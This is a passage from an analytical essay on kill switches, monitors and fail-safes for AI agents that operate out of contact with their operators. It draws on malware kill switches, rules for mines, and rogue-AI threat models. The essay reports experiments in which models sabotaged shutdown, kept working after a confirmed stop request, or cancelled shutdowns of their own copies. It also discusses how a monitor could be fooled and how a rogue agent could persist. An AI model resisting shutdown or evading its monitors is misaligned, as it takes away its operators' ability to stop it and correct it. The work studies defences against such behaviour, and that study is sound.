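A monitor is most valuable when it fails for different reasons from the agent. Suppose the agent goes wrong in one mission in 100, and the monitor misses one failure in ten. If the two are independent, one mission in 1,000 ends with an undetected failure. Now suppose that a fifth of the agent's failures have a cause that also disables the monitor. The rate becomes:

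0.01 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.0028

That is almost three times as high. A monitor ten times better at catching the other failures would reduce it only to about 0.0021. The operator would then gain more by removing the shared cause than by improving the monitor further.

The most obvious reason a monitor and an agent might fail together is that they share a model. If the monitor is a second copy of the agent's model, any backdoor or bad habit from training will be in both, and a lie that deceives one may well deceive the other. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers persuaded Claude that it was doing authorised security work, and another copy of Claude that read the same story might have believed it too. Ee and colleagues would consider using a copy as the monitor, with extra measures against collusion, but note that a monitor with separate weights would be harder to compromise along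 with the agent. Even models with separate weights may make similar mistakes if they learned from similar data.

They also suggest giving the monitor a simpler model, a narrower task and fewer tools, so that an attacker has fewer ways to compromise it. But a simple monitor may fail to understand what a more capable agent is doing. The car avoids this problem because braking is much simpler than driving, whereas judging whether an unusual payment serves the company may take as much understanding as deciding to make it.

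An operator can partly avoid this trade-off by using two monitors. A small fixed program could check fingerprints, budgets and permitted actions, while a language model looks for suspicious patterns. If the model can add restrictions but never remove those set by the program, an adversary who fools the model still has to get past the program's fixed limits. This fits Zheng and colleagues' advice to use AI models as assistants and have something else check their output wherever possible.

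Even a well-designed monitor can fail if it shares inputs with the agent and those inputs are wrong. If an F-16's navigation system wrongly reported which way was up, the jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) could roll it upside down and pull it into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that incoming data are plausible and that every component is still sending signals. Auto GCAS doesn't intervene if a system it relies on has failed, and the pilot keeps flying. An unattended agent has no pilot, so it would be unsupervised if its monitor stopped intervening.

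Ee and colleagues suggest giving an agent's monitor read-only access to the agent's outputs and no shared memory. This stops a corrupted memory from directly affecting both the agent and the monitor, but the monitor still has to read what the agent produces, which may include a false log or text planted by an outsider. The invoice agent's monitor could instead get its figures from the bank. The monitor of an agent inside a foreign network will often have no such independent source.

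The agent and its monitor may share a machine. Ee and colleagues recommend running the monitor in an independent software environment, so that an attacker who breaks into the agent's environment doesn't automatically control the monitor too. But an adversary who controls the shared machine can alter either one, whatever privileges the monitor has. Ee and colleagues acknowledge that none of their design choices provides a robust guarantee.

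Separate hardware gives better protection. Cassini's power system could act while the main computer was off, and Oktenli recommends making an AI system's permission to act depend on hardware that the system doesn't control. A drone can carry an extra chip for this purpose, though an adversary who captures the drone also gets the chip. An agent that moves through a target's network can't bring hardware with it, so its monitor has to run on the target's computers.

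## How can an agent be stopped when nobody can reach it?

A monitor that detects a problem still needs a way to stop the agent. An operator would normally send a command or switch off the computer, but may be unable to do either without contact. The operator therefore has to build in a fail-safe and decide what will trigger it before releasing the agent.

A company could set its invoice agent to stop when the clerk sends a command, when the agent hasn't heard from the clerk for three days, on 31 March, when it detects that it is running outside the company's network, or when its monitor raises an alarm.

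| Trigger | Does it need contact? | How it fails | Who else could trigger or block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's command (kill switch) | Yes, at the moment of stopping | The command never arrives, or the agent ignores it | Anyone with the operator's key can trigger it; anyone who cuts the link can block it |
| Operator's silence (dead-man timer) | Yes, at intervals, to keep the agent running | A broken link stops a healthy agent, or a careless operator keeps renewing a bad one | Anyone who cuts the link can trigger it; anyone with the key can block it |
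| Fixed expiry date | No | The harm comes before the date, or the clock is wrong | Anyone who controls the clock |
| Leaving a permitted area | No | The harm happens inside the area, or the agent has the wrong location | Anyone who can falsify the location |
| Onboard alarm | No | The monitor misses a problem or reports a false one | Anyone who can deceive or disable the monitor |

The dead-man timer is named after a control that brakes a train if the driver stops holding it down. It complements a kill switch because an adversary who jams the link disables the kill switch but also blocks renewals, which sets off the timer. The operator can also use the timer as a slow kill switch by not sending the next renewal. With a limit of 72 hours, an agent that acts once every two seconds could still perform 129,600 actions after the last renewal. A shorter limit would reduce that number but cause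 more needless stops.

Regular renewals don't suit the covert missions that Ee and colleagues describe, because they require the messages that the operator wanted to avoid. That leaves the expiry date, the area limit and the alarm. An expiry date is the simplest because it needs only a clock, but it doesn't respond to events. If an adversary captures an agent on the second day of a 60-day mission, the adversary may be able to use it for the remaining 58 days. An alarm could stop the agent within seconds, provided the monitor recognises the capture. An area limit also responds quickly, but only when the agent leaves its permitted area. It suits a drone better than a software agent, which often has to rely on the machine it is running on for its location.

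### Fail-safes for mines

States have had to build fail-safes into some weapons for over a century. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 forbids laying unanchored contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. This limit works like a dead-man timer. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, which amounts to an area limit. Torpedoes must become harmless when they miss.

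The convention had large gaps. States without suitable mines only had to convert their old ones "as soon as possible", and the rules applied in a war only if every country fighting it had joined. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal article on its history, the convention has never strictly applied in any war since. It also covers only contact mines, so it effectively excludes modern mines that sense a ship without touching it. Even so, the article concludes that the convention has influenced customary law, the rules that develop from what states do and accept as binding.

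*Amended Protocol II* to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a later treaty that states adopted in 1996, sets numerical reliability limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. Designers must ensure that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If an army scatters 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may still be live after a month and up to ten after four months. States could delay compliance by up to nine years for mines they had already made.

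If the main mechanism fails in 10% of mines, the backup may fail in only 1% of those:

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

The backup can be this effective only if it doesn't share the main mechanism's weaknesses. A battery is a good choice because it runs down without anything triggering it. Similarly, an operator can give a software agent passwords that expire or a rented computer that switches off when the rental ends. These limits hold even if the agent's own software has failed, as long as the agent can't get replacements.

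Fail-safes are also much easier to test than an agent's general behaviour. By the 3 ÷ n rule, an operator needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show a failure rate below one in 1,000, which takes about two days if each trial lasts a minute. These tests would cover only ordinary faults, not an adversary trying to disable the mechanism.

### Stuxnet, WannaCry and Mozi

Malicious software offers a closer comparison, since it runs on other people's machines and its makers may lose contact with it.

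Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, had an expiry date. Securelist's *The Day The Stuxnet Died* traces it to a single stored value, which stopped the worm from infecting USB sticks after 24 June 2012. In Defense One's *Stuxnet's kill switch seen as unusual feature* (2012), a manager at the security company Symantec explains that the code still runs after that date, but checks the infected machine's date before copying itself. A machine whose clock was behind could therefore have kept spreading the worm.

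The date did little to limit the damage, because it came three years after the worm's release and two years after security researchers had discovered it. An expiry date also didn't commit the makers to ending the campaign. An earlier version was due to stop spreading on 4 July 2009, and they built its successor twelve days before that. SecurityWeek's *After Stuxnet Dies, Iran's State Media Calls It Failure* mentions two related programs with other triggers. Duqu had a lifespan of 30 days, much shorter than Stuxnet's. Flame's controllers sent it a kill command soon after its discovery to remove all traces of it. They seem to have done this more for secrecy than for safety.

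WannaCry was a worm that encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. Each copy first tried to connect to a web address that nobody had registered, and continued only if the connection failed. Sophos' *WannaCry Aftershock* credits two British researchers, Marcus Hutchins and Jamie Hankins, with ending the attack on 12 May 2017 by registering the address.

Hutchins registered the address without knowing what effect this would have. In *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), he explains that he registered several thousand such addresses a year to track malicious software. An employee first told him that registering this one had set off the encryption. To check, Hutchins ran the worm on a test machine, and nothing happened. When he blocked its connection to the address and ran it again, it encrypted the machine.

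WannaCry's makers may not have intended to build a kill switch. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) gives two main theories: that they wanted a way to stop the worm if it spread too far, or that they were trying to hinder security researchers' analysis. Hutchins and Sophos both favour the second.

As a fail-safe, the mechanism had two serious flaws. Anyone could trigger it for the price of a web address, which was fortunate in this case. The worm also kept working wherever it couldn't reach the address, whereas a dead-man timer would have stopped it. NVISO's *Wcry ransomware additional analysis* (2017) points out that this included networks that connect to the internet through a proxy, an intermediate server that many companies use. Stopping one version also didn't stop others, and within three days researchers had found new versions that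 used different addresses. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) announced that the company had registered one of these addresses and was seeing about one connection per second.

Mozi's kill switch was much harder for outsiders to use. Mozi was a botnet, a network of hacked devices that criminals control. According to The Record, it had infected more than 1.5 million devices, such as home routers and cameras, since 2019. China arrested its creators in 2021, but the botnet ran for about two more years. In August 2023, its activity collapsed in India and, a week later, in China. ESET's *Infamous IoT botnet Mozi taken down via a kill switch* (2023) attributes the collapse to an update that shut down the original program. The update carried a valid digital signature, which required the creators' secret key. ESET thinks the sender was either the creators or the Chinese police, perhaps with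 the creators' help.

### A command that only the operator can give

A kill switch has to work for the operator as a last resort and resist interference from everyone else, including anyone who captures the agent and the agent itself, which may have a reason to keep running. Making the switch easier for the operator to use tends to make it easier for others to use too, and protecting it more heavily increases the risk that it will fail when the operator needs it.

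Digital signatures resolve part of this conflict. The operator signs each command with a secret key, and the agent carries a matching public key that can check signatures but can't make them. Someone who captures one agent therefore can't use its contents to command the others. Each command also has to be valid only once or for a short time. Otherwise, an adversary could record a renewal and resend it to keep a dead-man timer from running out.

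A signature proves that the sender had the key, but not who the sender was or whether they had any right to use it, as the Mozi case shows. A thief with the key could shut down every agent at once, and an operator who loses the key can't shut down any. Requiring keys from two people would make theft harder but loss more likely.

Ee and colleagues suggest building a hidden trigger into the agent that only the operator knows. The two main obstacles they see are delivering the trigger without exposing the operator and removing from the training data anything that would let the agent recognise or disable the mechanism. The second obstacle is a reason to be wary, because a fail-safe that depends on the agent's ignorance will get weaker as agents get better at working things out. A signature remains hard to forge even if the agent knows how the check works.

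But the agent, or the software around it, still has to act on a valid command. An adversary who fully controls the machine can remove the signature check, the timer and the monitor together. The operator must then rely on limits enforced outside that machine, such as passwords that expire.

### Do models stop when told to?

In 2025, the nonprofit Palisade Research gave AI models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish.

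Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with 1,000 runs of each version on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the original instructions, the model complied immediately in 7% of runs, although the researchers counted even a brief delay to save its work as a failure. When they warned it that a shutdown message might come and that it must comply, the rate rose to 84%. When they told it that shutdown took priority over all other instructions, it complied every time, even in the version where they added that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. Two OpenAI models also complied in all 500 runs of each of these last two versions.

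The researchers concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive. The model had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which took priority. Palisade had tried clearer instructions, which did not eliminate the resistance. Google DeepMind confirmed that these worked less well than its own, and took this as more evidence that small differences in wording matter a great deal.

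A commenter objected that the result fits the older worry about self-preservation well. On this view, a model resists because being switched off would stop it from finishing almost any task, and an explicit instruction outweighs that reasoning without removing it. One of the researchers replied that resisting shutdown to finish a particular task is different from a general tendency to stay switched on, and that the first alone could explain the results. The commenter saw no real difference, because a more capable model could apply the same reasoning to many more tasks. An operator has reason to worry either way, since nobody can clarify the instructions once the agent is out of contact.

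More recent experiments cover more models and situations. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, took recordings of agents doing software work, inserted a request to stop, and recorded what the model did next. They ran 63,000 of these tests on seven models. The models could check the request's signature, and they failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. In a smaller experiment without signatures, they also planted fake requests in files and other data that the agents read. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks:

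| Model | Failed to obey a real request, with signature check | Failed to obey a real request, without | Obeyed a planted fake, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
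| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, the models that were best at obeying real requests also tended to obey the most fake ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for most of the fakes, while Qwen ignored all of them and almost half of the real requests. The signature check seems to help a lot, but the version with signatures also told the models who their operator was and reminded them that they could check, which may explain some of the improvement. Biyani and colleagues also caution that models that ignore basic forged requests might still obey subtler ones.

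Some models kept working after confirming that a request to stop was genuine. In tests based on real developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after this confirmation. The models often said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. When Kimi K3 was asked to stop because it had used most of its budget, it wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". These tests measured only how a model responded to a request, so they wouldn't detect an agent that had prevented its operator from sending one.

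*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found much more resistance. In its scenarios, a simulated person leaves the agent to carry out a decision about itself, such as shutting down, handing its work to a replacement or giving up access, and then says nothing more. Across 15 models and 6,944 runs, agents tried to prevent, delay or reverse the change in 26.4% of runs, and in 70% of those the change never happened. Resistance ranged from 4% of runs for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

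Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted more than any other model in this study, but it nearly always obeyed real requests in the other. The studies measure different things. Biyani and colleagues gave direct orders to stop, whereas Zhang and colleagues left the decision to the agent and deliberately made resisting tempting. Zhang and colleagues also counted milder behaviour, such as handing the decision back to the person, which can be reasonable. But an agent out of contact often has to act on its own judgement with nobody watching, so the higher rates in their study may better indicate the risk.

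Their results also suggest that self-preservation and concern for the task both contribute to resistance. Agents that resisted cited the consequences for themselves in 37% of cases, for their task in 30% and for other people in 19%. In one set of scenarios, agents blocked permanent deletion 24% of the time, but blocked a switch to a restricted mode only 12% of the time. But a coding agent told to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of runs, and in 54% when the memory also held a clinic's only copy of some notes, a case in which many operators would welcome a delay.

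Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* discusses giving an AI system the primary goal of being turned off, so that it would have no reason to resist shutdown. However, such a system might misbehave to make someone turn it off, or, if it could turn itself off, it might do so before starting any work.

A simpler precaution is to avoid relying on the agent's cooperation. When the agents in Zhang and colleagues' study had to carry out the change themselves, their resistance succeeded 82% of the time, often because they promised to act and then didn't. When the change would happen unless they blocked it, their resistance succeeded less than half the time, although they resisted slightly more often. This is a reason to prefer timers and expiry dates to commands that the agent has to carry out. When agents resisted shutting down a related agent, such as another copy of themselves, they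 intervened directly in 70% of cases, for instance by cancelling the shutdown. This is a reason to give control of the fail-safe to a separate program instead of another copy of the agent's model.

### Stopping without causing harm

Even a fail-safe that works perfectly can do harm if it stops the agent at the wrong moment. A car that switches off its controls at motorway speed may crash, and a drone that cuts its motors falls on whatever is below. Suppose an agent repairing a power grid has disconnected a damaged line and rerouted the electricity through a second line, but hasn't yet reduced the load to keep the second line from overheating. Stopping the agent at that point may leave the grid in more danger than before the repair began.

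The designer therefore has to choose a safe state, a condition in which the agent can stop acting without causing harm. The car might park at the side of the road, and the invoice agent might finish the current payment without starting another. The repair agent has no single safe state. Early in the job, it should probably restore the original connections, but later it may be safer to finish. Designers can make this easier by dividing the work into short steps and making sure the agent can stop safely after each one.

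Reaching a safe state takes time, so the fail-safe has to act early enough. If a drone needs six minutes to fly home and land, a fail-safe that triggers with four minutes of battery left acts too late. An expiry date helps here because the agent can avoid starting a repair it won't have time to finish, but a misaligned agent would also know how long it had left.

An agent that an adversary has captured shouldn't finish the repair. The operator could give that job to a simple, separate program, like the one that only brakes in the car example. Such a program can park a car or undo a recorded list of changes, but it may be unable to complete an unusual repair. For some tasks, the operator will have to choose between leaving the work half done and letting a suspect agent continue. If both options could be catastrophic, the agent shouldn't start that task while out of contact.

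### Copies and harm already done

Stopping one agent may leave others running. Suppose an operator sends a stop command to 100 copies, and each has a 99% chance of receiving it and stopping. If those chances are independent, the probability that all of them stop is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The chance that at least one copy survives is therefore 63%. An expiry date works better if every copy carries it, because the operator doesn't have to find them all. But a copy could still survive if its clock is wrong or it has been altered.

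The standard for mines would be far too lax for agents that can copy themselves. If one in 1,000 mines still works after 120 days, an army that scattered 10,000 leaves ten working mines, and that number doesn't grow. If ten out of 10,000 agents survived and doubled their number every day, there would be more than 10,000 again in ten days. The operator can reduce this risk by not giving an agent the access it would need to copy itself.

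A stopped agent may also leave files behind, including its model and passwords, for someone else to find. Devices infected by Mozi, for example, kept the replacement program that the kill switch had installed. Ee and colleagues suggest that a monitor that detects tampering could make the agent destroy itself.

Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. WannaCry had been spreading for more than five hours when Hutchins registered the address, and the files it had encrypted by then stayed encrypted. To repair the harm, people need to know which systems an agent changed and how. An agent that destroys itself may destroy the only record of those changes, and an agent out of contact can't send its operators a copy first.

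## How much worse is capture or loss of control than a failed mission?

Every fail-safe will sometimes stop an agent that was working properly, and the operator loses the mission needlessly. Ee and colleagues think operators should accept these losses, because capture or loss of control would probably do far more harm than a failed mission. They give no figures to support this judgement. The harm from capture is easier to check, because leaked cyber weapons have already contributed to billions of dollars of damage. Lasting loss of control could be much worse, but that depends on whether an agent could keep itself running without its operator.

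### Four outcomes

Suppose an intelligence service sends an agent into a foreign ministry's network to copy documents. If the agent shuts down on the second day, the mission has failed. If it strays into a hospital's network before its monitor stops it, that is a deviation. If the ministry's security team takes over the agent or copies its model, the team has captured it. If the agent keeps copying itself from network to network and nobody can stop it, the service has lost control of it, perhaps for good.

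| Outcome | Size | Reach | Duration | Can anyone undo it? | Who mainly pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed mission | The cost of the mission and whatever it would have achieved | Usually the operator | Until the operator tries again | Mostly, by trying again | The operator |
| Deviation | Anything from a nuisance to serious damage | The target and systems connected to it | Until someone contains it | Partly, if backups exist | The owners of those systems |
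| Capture | Depends on what the adversary takes | Anyone the adversary chooses to attack | Possibly years | Passwords can change, but a copied model stays copied | The operator at first, then third parties |
| Lasting loss of control | Unknown, possibly catastrophic | Possibly many countries | As long as any copy survives | Only by finding every copy | Third parties |

An operation at the lowest level in Ee and colleagues' definition costs up to $1 million. If the target notices the agent, the operator may also lose access to the network, but it still has the model and can try again. Ee and colleagues recount how attackers got into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant and tried to cause an explosion. The attackers were discovered because they twice triggered a shutdown by accident, which was a good outcome for everyone else.

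Some failed missions do great harm to outsiders. By some estimates, the Allied codebreaking programme Ultra shortened the Second World War by two to four years, so many more people could have died if it had failed. Ee and colleagues point out that intelligence rarely has such a decisive effect. But an operator whose agent is repairing a power grid, for example, can't assume that stopping early will do little harm or will harm only the operator.

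### What an adversary gains from a capture

An adversary who redirects a live agent can do anything the agent can do. In one of Ee and colleagues' scenarios, a hostile state gains access to an agent's command channel and turns it against the operator's own infrastructure. An operator without contact with the agent might not find out until the damage appears. This form of capture ends when the agent stops, so a working fail-safe can still limit the harm.

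If someone steals the agent's credentials or model, the harm can continue long after the agent has stopped. The operator can cancel a stolen password but can't make a thief delete a copied model. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, warn that someone could rebuild such an agent from the model's weights alone. The thief would also avoid much of the development cost. Ee and colleagues expect the first of these agents to cost tens of millions of dollars to develop, which might limit them to the United States and China. In their illustrative timeline, a few other states and perhaps organised criminals follow one to three years after the first agents, and most technically skilled people follow after three to seven years. A single theft could shorten those delays considerably.

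An agent that works without a connection to its operator is especially exposed to this kind of theft, because its model has to be stored locally, possibly on a machine that the adversary controls. If the model stays on the operator's servers, an adversary who seizes the agent's machine doesn't get the weights, but the agent needs a connection for every step.

An adversary may also learn from a stopped agent's files and traces which weaknesses the agent used, what it was looking for and who sent it. The adversary can then repair those weaknesses or use them against somebody else. If the agent destroys itself, the adversary can learn less from it, but still has any records already made of the agent's activity.

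The best-known example of such a loss involves ordinary software. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows. After its release in April 2017, two destructive worms used it, WannaCry in May and NotPetya in June. Dubber and Lazar put the damage from the two at more than $14 billion. The NSA had built the tool for its own operations, but the companies and public services harmed by its loss had no part in them.

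Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools, so this case shows how much harm extraction can do, but not how likely an adversary is to capture an agent in the field. Stealing a model also looks worse than stealing these tools in one respect. Microsoft had released a patch for the Windows flaw a month before the leak, and EternalBlue was useless against any computer with the patch. A stolen model could search for new flaws after defenders had patched the old ones. Its value would still decline as defenders obtained better models, but probably more slowly than EternalBlue's.

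### Software that spread further than intended

On 2 November 1988, a program now called the Morris worm began copying itself across the early internet. Within 24 hours it had infected thousands of computers, about 10% of those connected, including some at universities, military sites and medical research centres. Its author, a graduate student, apparently hadn't meant to do damage. Within days, the US defence research agency DARPA funded the first organisation dedicated to coordinating responses to such incidents.

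NotPetya was a deliberate Russian attack on Ukraine, but it spread around the world and caused billions of dollars in losses. The combined damage from NotPetya and WannaCry was about ten times the $1.4 billion threshold at which Stix and colleagues no longer classify an incident as a deviation.

Both worms were only a few hundred kilobytes, and neither could adapt. This supports Dubber and Lazar's argument that software doesn't have to be clever to do enormous harm. Because the worms couldn't adapt, defenders could stop them once they understood how they worked. An agent could look for another way to spread when defenders blocked the first, so its damage might continue for longer, though past worms don't show how much longer.

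Because third parties bear most of these costs, an operator may take risks that make no sense for everyone else. Suppose a mission is worth $5 million to its operator and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million, twice what the mission is worth. But if the operator would bear only 1% of the damage, its own expected loss is $100,000, so it still has a strong financial reason to go ahead.

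### The case for extreme severity

Dubber and Lazar liken a rogue physical weapon to an industrial accident, because it eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition. They contrast it with a rogue cyber agent, which can copy itself onto computers around the world. Defenders would have to remove every copy, and with billions of potentially vulnerable devices online, they might never be certain that they had.

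Dubber and Lazar also expect states to build these agents to attack critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water, and to deploy them before testing them properly because rivals are doing the same. If control then failed, the agent might keep its original target. Ee and colleagues worry that a population of rogue agents could keep pursuing a military goal, such as destroying a particular adversary, after the government that set the goal had changed its mind.

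Copies in several countries would be difficult to remove even with good technical tools, because cloud companies, police forces and governments with competing interests would have to cooperate. Ee and colleagues note that large botnets can stay active for years, and that illegal online markets have reappeared within months of a shutdown. A rogue agent might also find a protector. Armed groups in Myanmar shelter online scam centres in return for money, and a weak or corrupt government might make a similar deal with an agent. Ee and colleagues call this highly speculative, because the agent would need exceptional diplomatic skill and most states would be afraid to trust it.

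An agent might cause the worst outcome, nuclear war, without being copied. Some of the satellites and networks that carry orders for nuclear weapons also serve ordinary military forces. An agent that disrupted them to hinder those forces could accidentally disable part of the nuclear command system, and the country under attack might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming. A Russian missile takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States, which leaves little time to find out what happened. If the operator had lost control of the agent, it couldn't call off the attack, and the other country might not believe the operator's explanation.

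This seems unlikely. States have strong incentives to avoid nuclear war, and nobody treated even NotPetya as grounds for a military response. Senior US commanders have called the cyber threat to their current nuclear command systems "fairly minimal", partly because much of the equipment is old and poorly connected, but modernisation will probably add connections. An agent that is still under control also poses this danger if its operator doesn't know which systems are linked to nuclear forces. Even a deviation contained within an hour could therefore be catastrophic.

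### What could a government do about a rogue AI?

If an agent spread around the world, governments would have few good ways to remove it. The RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options that the United States might be able to carry out alone, quickly and worldwide.

| Option | Reach | Main cost | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
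| Nuclear explosions in space, to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse | Strong over roughly 100,000 square kilometres per explosion | Widespread damage to power and communications, and a risk of nuclear war | Buildings shield many computers |
| Shutting down the internet | Potentially most of the world, but never every connection | Severe disruption to finance, public safety and infrastructure | The AI may find other connections, and existing copies remain |
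| Releasing other AI tools against it | Wherever the tools can spread | The tools might get out of control themselves | Nobody has shown that they would work |

Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 nuclear explosions to cover the mainland United States with a strong electromagnetic pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the Earth's land. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside it tenfold. Power lines are easier to damage than data centres, so the attack might do more harm to people than to the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the attack for the start of a war.

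The internet has no central off switch. The United States would have some advantage in disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its top level have their headquarters there. But stored copies of its records would keep many lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would mean dealing with more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

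Vermeer considers AI tools more promising, though highly speculative. One design would use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and another would find and delete its copies. The second might need so much independence to compete with the rogue AI that people could lose control of it too. It would have an important advantage because its makers could give it entire data centres, while the rogue AI would have to take computing power wherever it could.

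These findings apply to an extreme case, in which an AI threatens humanity and can survive without human maintenance. That is far beyond the minimum in Ee and colleagues' definition. Vermeer also leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre or isolating a network, while describing them as likely to be critical. The study therefore gives no reason to think a small outbreak would be unstoppable. It shows that governments can't count on a quick global remedy if an outbreak gets large, and Vermeer recommends that they plan with partners before a crisis.

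A related RAND exercise suggests the same conclusion. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four sessions in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants wanted a response plan ready before the crisis began.

### Why a rogue agent might not last

Ee and colleagues don't expect lasting loss of control from early agents. The main obstacle is money. Software needs no fuel or ammunition, as Dubber and Lazar point out, but it does need computers, and somebody has to pay for them unless the agent steals computing time.

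Suppose each copy of an agent needs computing that costs $2 an hour, or $48 a day. With $10,000, one copy could run for about 208 days, but 100 copies would use up the money in about two. More copies help the agent survive only if they bring in more than they cost. An agent could avoid this expense by stealing computing time, but a sudden rise in use can alert the owner, who can then cut the agent off. Dubber and Lazar also acknowledge that a large model runs slowly when its parts are on scattered machines with poor connections between them.

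A rogue agent would also have to stay rogue. Its goals could drift as it worked, and its former operator might regain control with a kill switch or by other means. Ee and colleagues admit that drift could make an agent either more or less dangerous. Drift is less reassuring for a large population of copies than for one agent, because copies that stopped seeking computing power would tend to disappear, leaving those that still sought it.

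Finally, steady enforcement might keep the number of copies low. Ee and colleagues compare such agents to "roaches of the internet", which are a nuisance but never take over. This would depend on whether authorities removed copies faster than the agents made them. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, their number grows by 30% each week, and authorities then remove a quarter of them. The population changes by a factor of 1.30 × 0.75 = 0.975 a week, so about 270 copies remain after a year. If the authorities remove only a fifth, the factor is 1.04, and there are about 7,700 copies after a year.

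A small loss of cooperation between countries, or an improvement in the agents, could therefore turn a shrinking population of agents into a growing one. Ee and colleagues are particularly concerned about new methods that would let an agent keep learning efficiently after its release, since it might then improve faster than defenders could respond. Defenders could use the same methods with far more computing power, but they would also have to be more careful.

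### What the evidence from 2026 adds

In the incidents of summer 2026, agents showed some of the abilities a self-sustaining population would need, such as coordinating in large numbers and reaching systems outside their tests. This makes it harder to argue that a rogue agent would be too clumsy to spread.

But these agents used computing power that somebody else provided, so the incidents provide little evidence about whether an agent could support itself. Ee and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which agents could navigate the websites of computing providers but had trouble with identity checks and other security measures. They also describe new payment services that let AI agents earn and spend money with little human involvement, so this obstacle may be shrinking.

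On this evidence, an agent that escaped today would more likely run out of resources or lose its access than become a permanent threat. But Ee and colleagues' reassurance applies only to early agents, and AI cyber abilities have improved faster than they assumed. They also warn that agents that are very difficult to shut down may appear soon after the first agents that can support themselves.

A captured agent wouldn't face the same obstacles. The adversary could pay for its computing, correct its goals when they drifted, and protect it from foreign police. A model that couldn't keep itself running for a month could therefore remain dangerous for years if a hostile government controlled it.

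## How readily should an agent shut itself down?

An onboard monitor can shut down an agent that was working as intended (a false stop) or fail to shut down a captured or runaway agent (a missed stop). Making the monitor more sensitive reduces missed stops but causes more false ones. Ee and colleagues recommend that automated shutdown "err on the side of termination" because they expect capture or loss of control to be far worse than a failed mission.

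They don't say how far an agent should err toward shutting down. An agent that shuts down at every odd reading will almost never finish a mission, so whoever builds the monitor has to decide how strong the evidence must be before it triggers a shutdown.

### A rule for stopping

Suppose a false stop causes a loss of M and a missed stop causes a loss of L. Let p be the probability, given what the monitor has observed, that the agent is compromised, meaning captured or out of control.

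| | Agent is healthy (probability 1 − p) | Agent is compromised (probability p) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | M | 0 |
| Continue | 0 | L |

Stopping costs (1 − p) × M on average, and continuing costs p × L. The operator should therefore want the agent to stop when:

p × L > (1 − p) × M, which gives p > M ÷ (M + L)

If a missed stop and an unnecessary stop are equally bad, the agent should stop only when it is more likely than not to be compromised. If a missed stop is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary one, the threshold falls to 1%, and if it is 9,999 times as bad, to 0.01%. Ee and colleagues' advice therefore points in the right direction whenever a missed stop is worse than an unnecessary one (L > M), but how many missions an operator should sacrifice depends on the ratio of L to M.

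### How much does an alarm prove?

A threshold of 1% sounds easy to reach, but an alarm from a fairly good monitor may fall short of it. Suppose that at any given check there is a one in 10,000 chance that the agent is compromised. The monitor catches 90% of compromised agents and raises a false alarm about 1% of healthy ones. In a million checks, the agent would be compromised in 100, and the monitor would catch 90 of those. It would also raise 9,999 false alarms. After an alarm, then:

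p = 90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

The agent is still about 99% likely to be fine, so stopping it is worthwhile only if L is more than about 111 times M. For a mission worth $1 million, a missed stop would have to cost more than $111 million. WannaCry and NotPetya did far more damage than that. If an agent could do harm on that scale, it should stop even though the alarm is almost certainly false.

The same arithmetic applies when the monitor raises no alarm. The chance of compromise is then about one in 99,000, so if L were more than about 99,000 times M, the agent should stop anyway. In that case the monitor isn't good enough for the mission, and the operator shouldn't send the agent.

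False alarms also accumulate, because a mission involves many checks. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of getting through 100 of them without a false stop is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

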